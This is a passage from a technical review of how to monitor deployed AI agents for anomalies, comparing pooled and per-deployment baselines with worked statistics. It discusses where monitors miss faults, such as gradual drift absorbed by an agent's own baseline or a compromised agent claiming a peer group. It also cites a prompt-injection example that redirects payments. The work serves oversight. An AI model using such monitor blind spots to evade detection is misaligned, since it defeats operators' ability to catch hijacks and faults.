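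This supports pooling the monitored stream more than pooling the reference data. The bank has to add up current decisions across components, but it can compare the total with a fixed limit, without a pooled baseline. The same is true of faults that arise between agents. If one agent is allowed to read customer records and another is allowed to send external email, a leak could pass through both while each behaves as usual, and the operator would have to link their traces to find it.

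A second simulation in the paper does use a baseline. It compares the mix of actions across a population with an expected mix, using the index

M₂ = 1 − D / log 2

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The index is 1 when the two mixes match and 0 when they do not overlap. The simulation has eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. The index gave a median warning of 65 steps before the prohibited action became common enough to count as a violation, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. But the simulated drift was set up to rearrange the harmless actions for 70 steps first, so an early warning was almost built in. The expected mix also comes from a model calibrated to the particular institution. The result is therefore a reason to monitor the whole mix of actions, and an operator could do that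 for a single deployment too.

### When customers will not share their logs

A company that runs agents for several customers may not be allowed to pool their logs. Traces can contain emails, medical details or trade secrets, and Google's monitor requires logs that include the content of prompts and responses. *FedLAD* (2025), a testbed for finding anomalies in logs, starts from the problem that institutions often cannot share sensitive operational logs with one another. *DP-FlogTinyLLM* (2026) adds that differing laws may prevent even a single organisation from moving its logs to one place.

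The usual way for sites to train a shared model without handing over their data is federated learning. *Anomaly Detection in Double-entry Bookkeeping Data by Federated Learning System* (Mashiko, Kawamata et al., 2025) explains the standard version, federated averaging. A server sends the current model to every site. Each site trains it briefly on its own records and returns the new parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The server averages them, weighting each site by its number of records, and the cycle repeats. If three customers have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 sessions, their weights are 10%, 30% and 60%, so the largest customer has the most influence on what counts as normal for everyone.

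The updates can leak information about the logs even when the logs stay local, as *DP-FlogTinyLLM* notes. One remedy is differential privacy, which here means limiting the size of each update and adding random noise, so that no single record has much effect on the result. Adding more noise increases privacy but usually makes the model less accurate.

Federated learning also lets one site damage the baseline for all. Zehra, Syed and Faseeha (2025), in *FedMon*, tested this on a monitor for clusters of cloud servers. When one simulated site sent malicious updates, averaging all the sites' updates made the detector worse, but the Krum rule, which rejects updates that differ from the rest, preserved its accuracy. A similar rule for AI agents might also reject legitimate updates from an unusual deployment.

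For simple measures, deployments can share summary statistics instead of models. Suppose two deployments with the same number of sessions average 14 and 26 tool calls per session, each with a standard deviation of 5. The operator can calculate from these figures that the pooled mean is 20 and the pooled standard deviation is √(5² + 6²), or about 7.8, just as if the raw logs had been pooled.

Mashiko and colleagues extend the idea to complex records, using the accounts of eight healthcare organisations. Each organisation compresses its records with its own secret function and shares only the compressed version. The organisations also compress a common set of artificial records, which lets an analyst translate the eight versions into one format and train a single detector. The exchange takes one round, and the machines that hold the accounts never have to connect to an outside network. The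 resulting detector outperformed detectors trained on one organisation's data. It also outperformed federated averaging, particularly when the organisations' data differed.

### What shared training gained and lost

The clearest published figures comparing federated with local training come from network traffic rather than AI agents. In *Federated Attention Autoencoders with a Stochastic Aggregation Scheme for Anomaly Detection*, Ilić, Savić and colleagues (2026) divided records from a standard collection evenly among 3 or 50 simulated sites. Their detectors were autoencoders, neural networks that compress a record and then rebuild it. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar records well, so a large error suggests an anomaly. Some also had a memory, a table of typical records in compressed form.

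The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity into one number with a maximum of 100.

| Training method | 3 sites | 50 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Each site alone | 87.8 (best site) | 95.3 on average, from 79.7 to 98.9 |
| Federated autoencoder | 95.3 | 96.2 |
| Federated, with memories averaged | 97.6 | 85.0 |
| Federated, with memory rows drawn at random from the sites | 98.2 | 98.9 |

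With 50 sites, plain federated training helped the weakest sites most, since the worst site scored 79.7 alone and the shared model scored 96.2. But the median site scored 97.4 alone, so at least half the sites would have done better without the shared model. How the server combined the memories mattered even more. Averaging blended each row of one site's table with whatever was in the same row of another's, so the result might not resemble any real record. Drawing whole rows from different sites kept the records intact.

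With three sites, sensitivity rose from 78.9% for the best local model to 92.1% for the federated autoencoder. The false-positive rate did not fall. Half of the test records were anomalies, so the published precision implies rates of about 0.8% for the local model and 1.1% for the federated one. It is also unclear how much of the gain in sensitivity came from having more data. Each site had roughly 100,000 training records when there were three sites and about 6,000 when there were 50, yet the sites with less data scored better on average. Differences in the training settings may explain this.

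The test also avoids the main difficulty with AI deployments, which is that normal behaviour can differ from one to another. Ilić and colleagues divided the records at random, so normal records were much the same at every site and there were few differences for pooling to hide. They also chose each detector's threshold to give the best score on the test set, which an operator without labelled anomalies could not do.

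Other studies suggest that differences between sites matter more than keeping data local. *FedAD-Bench* (2024) compared federated training across three sites with central training on all the data. Central training did better in 8 of 20 experiments and federated training in 4. *FedDyMem* (2025) tested image detectors at sites whose normal images differed in kind, and plain federated averaging did substantially worse than central training. Sharing condensed examples of normal images, while keeping parts of each model specific to its site, reduced the average gap to about one percentage point. *Entente* (2025) used network logs and formed sites from clusters of machines, so the sites had different data. Its shared model did better than local models at the three sites compared, but all three came from the same collection of logs and were probably more alike than unrelated customers' deployments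 would be.

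## The case for combining the two

A deployment's own history gives the better baseline once there is plenty of it, but until then the operator has only the pooled baseline. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Godahewa, Bandara and colleagues, 2020) recounts a general argument for a compromise from the statisticians Gelman and Hill. A model fitted to one case tends to pick up noise when data is scarce, while a model fitted to all cases ignores the differences between them.

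An operator can average the two baselines, pool only similar deployments, share just the tools of measurement, or score every session against both baselines.

### Weighting a deployment's own mean against the pool's

Partial pooling estimates how many tool calls are normal for a deployment as

estimate = w × own mean + (1 − w) × pool mean

The weight w depends on how far each mean is likely to be from the deployment's true average. The mean of n sessions has an error with variance s²/n, where s² is the within-deployment variance. The pool mean is wrong by however much this deployment differs from the average one, and the variance of that difference is the between-deployment variance, t². The two errors are independent, so the error of the mixture has the variance

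w² × s²/n + (1 − w)² × t²

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which means that w × s²/n = (1 − w) × t². Solving for w gives

w = n / (n + s²/t²)

The ratio s²/t² is therefore the number of sessions at which the two means count equally. In the running example it is 25/75, or one third, so a deployment's own mean outweighs the pool mean after one session. Suppose a new deployment makes 10 calls in its first session and the pool mean is 20. The weight on its own mean is 0.75 and the estimate is 12.5. If its mean is still 10 after three sessions, the weight is 0.9 and the estimate is 11.

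The pool's mean gets much more weight if deployments are nearly alike. With a between-deployment standard deviation of 1 instead of 8.66, the ratio is 25, so a deployment needs 25 sessions before its own mean gets as much weight as the pool's. If those 25 sessions averaged 18 calls, the estimate would be 19.

The monitor also needs a threshold. A new session varies around the estimate for two reasons: sessions differ from one another, with variance s², and the estimate itself is uncertain, with variance w × s²/n. (Before the first session, that uncertainty is simply t².) With the threshold at two standard deviations, the deployment that averages 10 calls has these limits:

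| Sessions so far | Estimate | Alert above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 25.7 |
| 3 | 11 | 22.4 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 20.8 |
| Very many | 10 | 20 |

The monitor's threshold moves gradually from the pooled value to the deployment's own, so nobody has to choose a day to switch. Denning's profiles for new users, which started with wide limits, worked on a similar principle.

The operator can estimate both variances from existing logs. The within-deployment variance, s², is the average of the variances inside each deployment. To estimate t², the operator subtracts s²/n from the variance of the deployments' observed averages, because sampling error in those averages slightly inflates their variance. With ten sessions from each deployment in the example, the observed averages would have a variance of about 77.5, and subtracting 2.5 leaves 75. With only four or five deployments, the estimate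 of t² will be very rough. Each measure also needs its own weight, since deployments may differ widely in their number of tool calls but hardly at all in the share of calls that fail.

Partial pooling helps only a little in the running example. After one session, its typical error is 4.3 calls, compared with 5 for the deployment's own mean, and after three sessions it is 2.7 compared with 2.9. When deployments are nearly identical, with a between-deployment standard deviation of 1 call, partial pooling cuts the error after one session from 5 calls to about 1, but the pool mean alone would do almost as well. Partial pooling clearly beats both means only when they are about equally reliable. With 25 sessions and the same nearly identical deployments, for example, each mean has a typical error of 1 call and partial pooling has an error of 0.7.

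As data accumulate, partial pooling also loses the pool's ability to reveal faults that were there from the beginning. For the agent that averages 45 calls because of a badly written tool description, the pool's weight after 1,400 sessions is about 0.0002 and the estimate is 44.99, so the monitor treats the fault as normal. The formula solves the cold-start problem, but an operator who wants to find such faults still has to compare the deployment with others separately.

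### Pooling with peers only

Much of the variance between deployments comes from their different roles. Suppose that order-status agents average 10 calls per session, and the standard deviation of their individual averages is only 3. A new order-status agent could then start with a threshold of 10 + 2 × √(25 + 9), or 21.7 calls. Starting from the whole pool would give a threshold of 40. A good peer group can therefore provide a threshold close to the final one before the agent has run.

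In *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling*, Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on people, using 27 days of logins by 7,504 employees of one large company. They counted how many different machines or services each user logged in to each hour, because an intruder with a stolen account often tries many machines in search of a weak one.

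The method has two stages. The first sorts users into groups, either by the division in their personnel records or by one of four algorithms. Three of these use data on which users connected to which machines, and the fourth uses changes in each user's hourly counts over time. The second stage fits a Poisson model, a standard model for counts, to the first 20 days. The software then flags a count in the last seven days if it lies above a range that should contain 99% of the values the model predicts.

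Hawryluk and colleagues compared six versions of the model, adding detail step by step. The last is hierarchical, which means that it treats the groups' figures for each login method as draws from a shared distribution, so that groups can borrow information from one another. These are the shares of hourly counts that each version flagged, with groups from personnel records and from the algorithm that gave the lowest final rate:

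| What the model allows to vary | Personnel groups | Algorithm's groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: one rate for everyone | 1.10% | 1.10% |
| Hour and weekday | 0.70% | 0.70% |
| Group | 0.70% | 0.69% |
| Group, hour and weekday | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| The same, plus login method | 0.60% | 0.57% |
| The same, with the hierarchical part | 0.61% | 0.57% |

The best versions reduced the number of alerts from about 4,800 to 2,500 across the test week's 439,689 counts. Most of that reduction came from allowing for the hour and weekday, which lowered the alert rate from 1.10% to 0.70%. Peer groups and login methods together lowered it further, to 0.57%.

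The hierarchical part of the model improved the statistical fit slightly but made almost no difference to the alerts. This is weak evidence against partial pooling, because there were at most 15 groups and several hundred thousand observations, so each group had plenty of data on its own. The model also fixed the spread between groups at a very wide value, so the estimate for each group drew little on data from the others. Hawryluk and colleagues present new users as a reason for using hierarchical models, but they excluded users with fewer than ten observations in the first 20 days.

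A more serious limitation is that nobody knew whether the logs contained an attack. Hawryluk and colleagues preferred the models with the fewest alerts, but a monitor that flagged nothing would rank best by that standard. They also did not fit a model to each user, so the study can't show whether group models do better than models based on individual histories.

Personnel records produced nearly as few alerts as the best algorithm, which suggests that labels an organisation already has may be a reasonable starting point for operators of AI agents. Hawryluk and colleagues warn, however, that people in the same division often do different work, and that a company may change someone's title or division on paper while they keep working in a different division. Labels for agents can also mislead, since an agent labelled "support" may have later gained access to refunds.

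### Sharing the measure and calibrating it locally

An operator can also measure every deployment the same way but set a separate baseline for each. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, MMC+, for AI models that read medical scans.

To compare this month's scans with earlier ones, software must first turn each image into a list of numbers. An earlier version of the system used a neural network that each hospital would have had to retrain on its own images. Retraining changes the numbers the network produces, so past and present scans can't be compared. MMC+ instead uses MedImageInsight, a large ready-made model that converts any image into 1,024 numbers and stays fixed.

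The local part is the reference distribution. MMC+ compares the last 30 days with a reference period in which staff had measured the AI model's accuracy. It calculates separate distances for the appearance of the images, for records such as the direction of the X-ray beam, and for the AI model's outputs. Any two ordinary months differ somewhat, so the software also measures how far apart windows inside the reference period are, and scales each distance accordingly:

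score = (distance − usual distance) / standard deviation of the usual distances

Suppose the usual distance at one hospital is 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A new distance of 1.6 scores 12. At a more variable hospital, with a usual distance of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the same distance scores only 2. MMC+ averages the three scores and raises an alert when the average is above 10.

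That threshold comes from Cantelli's inequality. For any distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the probability of a value above T is at most 1/(1 + T²). Setting this bound to 1% gives a T of about 10. This threshold doesn't depend on the scores being normally distributed, but it is very cautious. If they were, a threshold of 2.3 would give a false-positive rate of about 1% and detect much smaller changes.

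Merkow and colleagues tested MMC+ on chest X-rays from Massachusetts General Hospital, using the last three months of 2019 as the reference period. The score rose sharply in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic changed which patients came in and how staff X-rayed them. MMC+ flagged none of the 234 windows before 10 March, the day the state declared an emergency, and 452 of the 479 later ones. If the change began that day, the 27 misses are consistent with the delay of a 30-day window, which at first still contains mostly older scans.

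A high score was a reason to check the AI model, but it did not always mean accuracy had changed. For enlarged hearts, accuracy stayed within its usual range in 71% of the windows below the threshold and 5% of those above it. For fluid in the lungs, the shares were 85% and 81%.

The tests covered only one hospital, so they do not show that the shared part works elsewhere. Merkow and colleagues say that a new site would need its own reference period and weights, and that their threshold is specific to this hospital. Results differed even within the hospital. The emergency room's score rose and stayed high, while an operating room in the outpatient centre had a 50-day gap in its scans and then no lasting change. A single score for the whole hospital could have hidden these differences.

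An operator of AI agents could copy the design by using one fixed language model to turn every deployment's traces into numbers, then scaling those numbers against each deployment's own ordinary weeks. A company with 300 agents would not have to train 300 detectors. It would still need a trustworthy period of history for each agent, so this approach does little to solve the cold-start problem.

The local reference also goes out of date. When Merkow and colleagues moved it to the last three months of 2020, the score returned to its normal range. This was almost certain to happen because the new reference included the pandemic, so it does not show that the AI model was accurate again. They therefore recommend an audit and any necessary repairs before the hospital resets the reference.

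### Keeping two scores

An operator can keep the two baselines separate and have the monitor score each session against both the deployment's own history and the pool. The operator can then use both results to decide how to respond.

| | Common in the pool | Rare in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| **Common in this deployment** | No action | Review the deployment once, then accept the behaviour or fix it |
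| **Rare in this deployment** | Check for a hijack or an unannounced change of role | Investigate at once |

The bottom row separates local anomalies, such as 24 calls from an order-status agent, from global ones, such as an agent deleting its own logs. The agent with the badly written tool description belongs in the top right cell. A mixture of the two baselines gives only one number for each case, so the operator can't tell from it which kind of problem they have.

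Vinay and Mangal (2024), in *SCADE*, use part of this scheme to look for attackers' commands in Microsoft's data centres. Attackers often misuse a machine's legitimate administrative tools, so the presence of a tool proves little. SCADE first scores how rare a command is across all machines. It breaks the record of each command, including the user and the device, into single terms and pairs of terms, and gives rare ones more weight. One of its two scoring formulas, BM25, comes from search engines and includes the factor

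log((N − m + 0.5) / (m + 0.5) + 1)

where N is the number of records and m is the number that contain the term. In a million records, a term that appears three times gets about 18 times the weight of a term that appears in half of them.

Only commands that are rare across the data centres, scoring more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, go on to a local check. SCADE collects five days of statistics on the user and the machine, such as how often that machine ran the command, and a second algorithm looks for outliers. SCADE classes the command as benign if it is normal for that user or machine, and otherwise raises an alert.

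This saves a lot of work on 18 million machines, but it would work less well for a mixed set of AI agents. Coding agents run shell commands all day, so if the pool includes them, a support agent's first shell command might not look rare, and SCADE's rule would discard it. The pairs of terms help somewhat, because an unusual pairing of user and device can raise the score of an otherwise common command.

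Classing rare commands as benign because they are familiar locally can also hide problems. SCADE found two certificate-dumping processes that someone had created for a test and left running for more than a year. Such processes would look normal in their own machines' recent history, which supports Vinay and Mangal's suggestion that customers may want to review commands in the benign class.

The evidence for SCADE's accuracy is limited. Vinay and Mangal report that in a preliminary trial, SCADE detected a red team's simulated attacks on test machines with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100%. They do not give the number of attacks or false alarms, and they did not compare the combined system with either layer alone.

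Speech researchers use a different rule for combining two scores. In *Speaker Verification Using Adapted Gaussian Mixture Models*, Reynolds, Quatieri and Dunn (2000) test whether a recording comes from a particular person. They divide the recording's probability under a model of that person's voice by its probability under a universal background model trained on many speakers, and accept the recording if the ratio is high enough. Systems of this kind had led the annual tests run by NIST, the American standards agency, since 1996.

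For an AI agent, the ratio would be

probability of the session under the deployment's own baseline / probability under the pooled baseline

For the order-status agent that averages 8 calls, a session with 8 calls is about four times as probable under the agent's own baseline as under the pooled baseline. A session with 24 calls is 77 times as probable under the pooled baseline as under the agent's own, so it looks much more like the work of some other agent. The ratio of the two probabilities can thus catch behaviour that SCADE's rule would discard because it is common elsewhere.

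However, the ratio can miss behaviour that is equally rare everywhere. If deleting logs accounts for one call in 100,000 both in this deployment and in the pool, the ratio is 1 and doesn't flag the deletion. The ratio suits speaker verification, where the alternative to the right person is another ordinary speaker, but a hijacked agent might behave unlike any ordinary agent. An operator who uses the ratio therefore needs a separate alert for behaviour that is rare in both baselines.

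In the speech work, Reynolds and colleagues build each speaker's model by adjusting the background model, relying on the speaker's own recordings for sounds with many examples and on the background model for the rest. This is partial pooling applied to each part of the voice separately, and it worked better than training the speaker and background models independently. A monitor could likewise rely on an agent's own history for the tools it uses daily and on pooled data for those it rarely uses.

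They also warn that a pool with too much data from one group produces a model biased towards that group. To avoid this, they suggest training separate models on male and female voices and then combining them. Suppose a company has 270 support agents that never use a shell and 30 coding agents that use it for 40% of their calls, all making the same number of calls. Shell calls make up 4% of the raw pool, but 20% if the two groups are weighted equally. The operator has to decide which figure should define "common in the pool".

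### A draft standard for agents

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format that combines several of these ideas specifically for AI agents. The paper is a single-author Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not endorsed the draft, and it reports no tests.

Under the draft, the software that runs an agent signs a record of every action, so an attacker cannot forge entries or delete them unnoticed. A monitor keeps two baselines for each agent, one from the last 24 hours and one from 90 days, because the longer one should reveal gradual changes that the shorter one adjusts to. Signed messages can carry these baselines to a new host, so an agent that moves keeps its history.

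The draft also defines peer groups, each with a stated purpose, a list of members, an expiry date and the signature of a recognised authority. The signature should stop a compromised agent from claiming to belong to a group in which its behaviour would look normal.

Each action gets a score from 0 to 1 that combines four parts: how fast the agent is acting, whether the mix of actions has changed, how likely the choice of tool was, and how well the action fits the peer group's baseline. Sharif leaves the weights to whoever builds the monitor, so the builder decides how much the peer group counts. If all four weights are equal, an agent that has misbehaved in the same way since launch could score 1 on the peer part and 0 on the others, for a total of 0.25. A harmless burst of ordinary requests could also score 0.25, from speed alone. The operator would need to see the separate parts to distinguish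 the two cases.

The draft's best argument for comparing an agent with its peers is that this can reveal an attacker who changes the agent's behaviour gradually. If the agent goes from 20 calls per session to 40 slowly enough for its own baselines to adapt, its peers still average 20, so the gap remains visible. Sharif therefore describes peer comparison as an independent reference. This holds only while the attacker affects one agent, because a malicious update to a model or tool that the whole group shares would change the peers' behaviour too.

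In the draft's worked example, every warning sign is a departure from the agent's own usual behavior, and none depends on a comparison with peers. The agent works for an online shop and normally makes payments of around $40, 95% of them through Stripe. A planted instruction makes it send $5,000 payments to a new recipient through another service, several times within 30 seconds.

Sharif published the first version of the draft in April 2026 and a second in August. Both have the same rules on baselines, peer groups and scoring, and the August version still omits the promised format for exchanging baseline records. Sharif's company sells a monitoring product built on the draft. A promotional post, *AEBA*, calls the product's detection and scoring method "patent supported", so the open draft does not settle how to weigh an agent's own history against its peers.

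### Poor groups and unusual deployments

Combining the two sources works badly when the pool does not resemble the deployment. Suppose an operator has a group of nearly identical agents that average 20 calls per session, with a between-deployment standard deviation of 1, and adds an order-status agent that averages 8. After 25 sessions, partial pooling gives equal weight to both means and sets the estimate at 14 and the threshold at 24.1. A session with 24 calls would not trigger an alert, although the agent's own history would have put the threshold at about 18. For a busy agent that averages 32 calls, the threshold after 25 sessions would be too low, at 36.1, and about one in five normal sessions would trigger an alert.

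The formula assumes that the new deployment comes from the same population as the others, and the operator can test this. If it does, the gap between its own mean and the group's after 25 sessions should have a standard deviation of about 1.4 calls. The order-status agent's gap of 12 is more than eight times that, so the agent clearly belongs in another group. The test is much weaker after one or two sessions, when the monitor depends most on the group.

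Grouping algorithms can also put a deployment in the wrong group. Godahewa and colleagues reduce this risk in forecasting by grouping the time series many times, with different numbers of groups or different starting points. They train a model for every group and average the resulting forecasts for each series. On eight public datasets, this was significantly more accurate than a single global model or separate local ones. The benefit may not carry over fully to anomaly detection. If half of the groupings place an agent with peers that average 10 calls and half with peers that average 40, the combined average of 25 may not match any agent.

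Grouping by behaviour can also hide faults. If one faulty tool makes eight support agents repeat their calls, an algorithm may well group those eight together, and each will look normal beside its peers. Grouping the agents by intended role would keep them with the healthy support agents and leave the fault visible. An operator could therefore form groups by role and use behaviour only to find members that do not fit. A person would then have to decide whether each of those agents has the wrong role label or is malfunctioning.

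## How the choice changes what is detected

A pooled baseline has to allow for ordinary differences between deployments, so it can miss a real change in one deployment if the change falls within that range. The two variances from the running example are enough to calculate how large a change it can miss.

### The score of a single session

Suppose that the operator knows a deployment's true mean and standard deviation, leaving aside the error that comes from a short history. Something then raises the number of tool calls per session by d. Against the deployment's own baseline, an average session now scores

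d / s

standard deviations, where s is the within-deployment standard deviation. If the deployment normally averages the same as the pool, the same session scores only

d / √(s² + t²)

against the pool, because the pool's spread also includes t, the between-deployment standard deviation. The score against the deployment's own baseline is therefore √(1 + t²/s²) times as high. With s = 5 and t = 8.66 this factor is 2, so 20 extra calls score 4 against the deployment's own history and 2 against the pool.

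The number of alerts differs by much more than a factor of two. With thresholds three standard deviations above the mean, a session triggers an alert above 35 calls under the deployment's own baseline and above 50 under the pooled one. If the deployment's average rises by 20 calls to 40 and its standard deviation stays at 5, most sessions exceed 35 calls and very few exceed 50.

| Extra calls per session | Own baseline flags | Pooled baseline flags |
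|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% of sessions | almost none |
| 10 | 16% | 0.003% |
| 15 | 50% | 0.13% |
| 20 | 84% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 40 | nearly all | 98% |

Both baselines catch an increase of 40 calls. The choice of baseline affects detection in the middle of the table, where an agent does two or three times its usual work but still less than the busiest deployments do every day.

As with the lower threshold used earlier, the results depend on how a deployment's average compares with the rest of the pool. A deployment that averages 35 calls now has a threshold of 50 with either baseline, so the choice makes no difference. A healthy deployment that averages 40 calls exceeds the pooled threshold in 2.3% of its sessions, about 17 times the intended rate of 0.13%.

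Overall, however, the pooled baseline doesn't produce more false alerts. It flags the intended 0.13% of all normal sessions, but more than four fifths of those false alerts come from the 1% of deployments that average more than 40 calls. The staff who run these deployments would soon learn to ignore the monitor, while everyone else would rarely get an alert.

The overall false-positive rates are equal, so the sensitivities can be compared directly. Averaged over all deployments, the pooled baseline catches 16% of sessions with 20 extra calls, and the per-deployment baselines catch 84%. If 2 in 1,000 sessions have an anomaly of this size, precision is about 19% with the pooled baseline and 56% with the per-deployment baselines.

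Lowering the pooled threshold to 35 calls would catch the shift in an average deployment as often as that deployment's own baseline does, but it would also flag 6.7% of all normal sessions, about 50 times as many as before.

These results depend on deployments differing greatly. If the between-deployment standard deviation is 1 instead of 8.66, the pool's standard deviation is 5.1 and its threshold is 35.3. The pooled baseline then flags 83% of sessions after a shift of 20 calls, compared with 84% for the deployment's own baseline. An operator with such similar deployments would gain almost no sensitivity from separate baselines.

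### A rule of thumb from blood tests

Doctors and vets face the same choice when they read a blood test. They can compare the result with the normal range for a healthy population or with the patient's own earlier results. *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation* (Flatland, Baral and Freeman, 2020) explains to vets how to choose between these comparisons using the index of individuality. This index is the variation between individuals divided by the variation within one individual, including measurement error (t/s in the notation above). Values above 1.67 count as high individuality and values below 0.7 as low.

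Measurements from 14 cats followed for six weeks illustrate the two cases. The cats' average levels of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, varied from 1.1 to 2.0 mg/dL. A cat at the low end could therefore have a large, medically important rise and still fall within the normal range for cats in general. Average sodium levels varied only from 151.5 to 155 mmol/L, so a range calculated for one cat would be close to the range for all cats, and the population range should work well.

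The running example has an index of 1.73, just inside the high category, and the version with nearly identical deployments has an index of 0.2. Under the scoring formula, at the 0.7 cut-off a shift has to be 22% larger to get the same score from the pool as from the deployment's own baseline, and at the 1.67 cut-off it has to be 95% larger. An operator could calculate the index from existing logs before deciding whether separate baselines are worth the trouble.

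The index has to be calculated for each measure. Røys, Viste and colleagues (2025), in *A Parametric Empirical Bayes Approach to Personalized Reference Intervals*, estimated from hospital records how much of the variance in nine blood measures comes from differences between people. The share was 92% for creatinine but only 43% for the hormone cortisol in men. With a long personal history, the width of a person's own range relative to the population's is

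√(1 − share of variance between people)

which gives 28% for creatinine and about three quarters for cortisol. In the running example the share is 75%, so a deployment's own range is half as wide as the pool's. An AI agent may similarly have a very individual number of tool calls and a quite ordinary rate of failed calls.

A narrower range does not necessarily cause more false alarms. Røys and colleagues tested a form of partial pooling on 30 healthy volunteers, building each personal range from population data and up to nine of the person's own results. The personal and population ranges should each have flagged about 5% of results. For phosphate, the population range flagged 5.4% and the personal ranges 3.7%. For one hormone, the population range flagged nothing and the personal ranges flagged 5.5%. But because all the volunteers were healthy, the test could not show whether narrower ranges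 catch more disease.

The calculations so far assume that every deployment has the same within-deployment variance, which is unlikely. *The Future of Tumor Markers*, a review of blood tests for cancer, distinguishes between estimating within-person variation from a group and estimating it from the person's own data. The same distinction applies to agents. Suppose one agent averages 20 calls with a standard deviation of 10, because its users ask for very different things. If the operator uses the agent's own mean but the usual standard deviation of 5, the threshold is 35 and 6.7% of normal sessions trigger an alert. For an agent with the same mean but a standard deviation of only 2, a threshold of 35 is needlessly high, since one based on its own data would be 26. Giving each deployment its own mean therefore provides only part of the benefit of a per-deployment baseline.

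### From single sessions to batches

An operator looking for a lasting change can average many sessions, which makes small shifts much easier to detect against a deployment's own baseline. In the running example, the mean of 25 sessions has a standard deviation of 1 call, so a shift of 3 calls reaches a threshold of three standard deviations.

Averaging sessions does little to help a pooled baseline detect smaller shifts, because it does not reduce the differences between deployments. The average of 25 sessions from a randomly chosen deployment varies around the pool mean with a standard deviation of √(t² + s²/25), which is 8.7 calls. A shift must therefore be about 26 calls to reach three standard deviations, and it would still need to be about 26 calls if the operator averaged a million sessions.

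Many drift tests instead check whether a batch of new values has the same distribution as a reference set. With a pooled reference, such a test tends to raise false alarms. A healthy deployment that averages 30 calls per session would fail with a batch of only 25 sessions, because they don't look like a random sample from a pool that averages 20. With a few hundred sessions, even a deployment that averages 20 would fail, because its sessions vary less than the pool's. Pooling can therefore cause missed anomalies or false alarms, depending on whether the monitor allows for differences between deployments or treats them as drift.

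### Five ways to monitor one model at four sites

*Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct published comparison. The study simulated monitoring of a model that uses MRI scans to predict whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a patient's breast cancer. Data from four sources stood in for four hospitals using the same model. The monitor used only the probabilities the model produced, so it did not require data on patients' later outcomes.

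The software compared each batch of predictions with a reference distribution using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative shares of two sets of values. For example, if 60% of the reference predictions are below 0.5 but only 35% of the new ones are, the gap at 0.5 is 0.25. The software then reshuffled the two sets 1,000 times to see how often chance would produce a gap as large as the biggest one, and reported drift if that happened less than 5% of the time.

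Rafael-Palou and colleagues compared five schemes. Three scored each site separately against a fixed reference: the evaluation data from all four sites (a pooled baseline), the evaluation data from that site alone, or the site's first batch of predictions in simulated use (both per-deployment baselines). A fourth, adaptive scheme also scored sites separately but gradually changed the reference. The fifth combined the predictions from all sites into one stream (a pooled monitored stream) and compared it with all the evaluation data.

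The adaptive scheme starts with the all-site reference and mixes in recent predictions from the site:

new reference = λ × all-site distribution + (1 − λ) × site's distribution

Both distributions are histograms with 100 bars. The weight λ starts at 1 and declines as the monitor accepts more data. When λ is 0.8, a bar that holds 10% of all-site predictions and 30% of the site's holds 14% in the new reference. This resembles partial pooling, except that λ follows a preset schedule instead of depending on the variances.

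The software updates the reference only after a batch in which it found no drift, to keep drifted data out. According to the paper, the batch's p-value must also be lower than the last one recorded. But a lower p-value means that the batch fits the reference less well, so the paper may have stated this condition backwards.

The software created artificial drift by replacing stretches of each site's predictions with random values drawn from a range based on the site's own mean and standard deviation. Rafael-Palou and colleagues tested three settings each for drift strength, drift duration and batch size, and ran each of the 27 combinations 500 times. The results below are averages, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Specificity is the share of drift-free batches that the monitor did not flag.

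| Scheme | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site's own evaluation data | 0.862 | 0.864 | 0.746 | 0.774 |
| Adaptive reference | 0.818 | 0.793 | 0.713 | 0.743 |
| Evaluation data from all sites | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.632 | 0.723 |
| Site's first batch in use | 0.657 | 0.799 | 0.756 | 0.685 |
| One combined stream | 0.551 | 0.927 | 0.912 | 0.671 |

The pooled reference had the highest sensitivity, but its specificity was only 0.652, so it also flagged about 35% of the batches without drift. A test of equal distributions should flag healthy sites that differ from the pool. Of the pool's 235 cases, 171 came from one site, so the monitor was mostly comparing the other three sites with that one. A stricter threshold would have reduced both the false alarms and the sensitivity. The published figures don't show whether the pooled reference would still have caught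 more drift than a site's own data at the same false-positive rate, so they don't contradict the calculation for single sessions.

The combined stream missed almost half of the drift, more than any other scheme. This fits the earlier calculation, in which doubling one deployment's tool calls barely moved the average over a hundred deployments. Merkow and colleagues similarly recommend monitoring a hospital's emergency room, operating rooms and clinics separately, because each has its own patients, equipment and routines. But the combined stream had the fewest false alarms, so it may still suit an operator who wants to hear only about changes large enough to affect the whole system.

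A per-deployment baseline gave the best F1 score when it was built from the site's own evaluation data, but it scored lower than the pooled reference when it was built from the first batch of predictions in use. The first batch is closer to what most operators of AI agents would use, since they rarely have evaluation data for each deployment and would have to learn from its early logs. But that batch was very small. The largest site had only 128 test cases, so with the published settings a batch probably held no more than about 20 predictions, and often far fewer. The first batch may also sometimes have contained drift, because the software injected drift at random points. We think the lower score was due more to the small size of the reference than to its being local.

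The ranking also depends on drift being common. Each stretch of injected drift covered 20% to 50% of a site's series. If only 1% of batches contained drift, and every scheme kept the same sensitivity and specificity, the combined stream would have the highest F1 score, at 0.13, just ahead of a site's own evaluation data at 0.11. The pooled reference would fall to last, at 0.05, behind the first batch at 0.06. No scheme would have a precision above about 7%. The finding that the pooled reference beat early local data may therefore not hold where drift is rare.

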